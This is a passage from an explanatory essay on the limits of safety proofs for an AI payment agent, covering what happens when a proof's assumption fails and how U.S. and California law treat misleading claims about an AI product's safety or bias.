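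Suppose a customer's bank starts paying twice when it receives the same payment number on two different days. The gateway's proof is still valid, but one of its assumptions is now false for everyone who uses that bank. The seller should tell those customers immediately, even if no money has gone missing, and stop advertising the £10,000 limit to anyone with an account at that bank.

The law already imposes liability for misleading wording, although the VIPER lawsuit ended before a court could apply it to a proof. California's act forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Smaller companies must obey ordinary advertising law, which in the United States requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. In December 2024 the Federal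 Trade Commission accused IntelliVision of claiming, without adequate evidence, that its face-recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. The company agreed not to make such claims again without proper testing.

The commission has also long held that small print cannot correct a false headline. The seller of the payment agent therefore could not safely keep the slogan "our agent is provably safe" and rely on a page of assumptions to qualify it.
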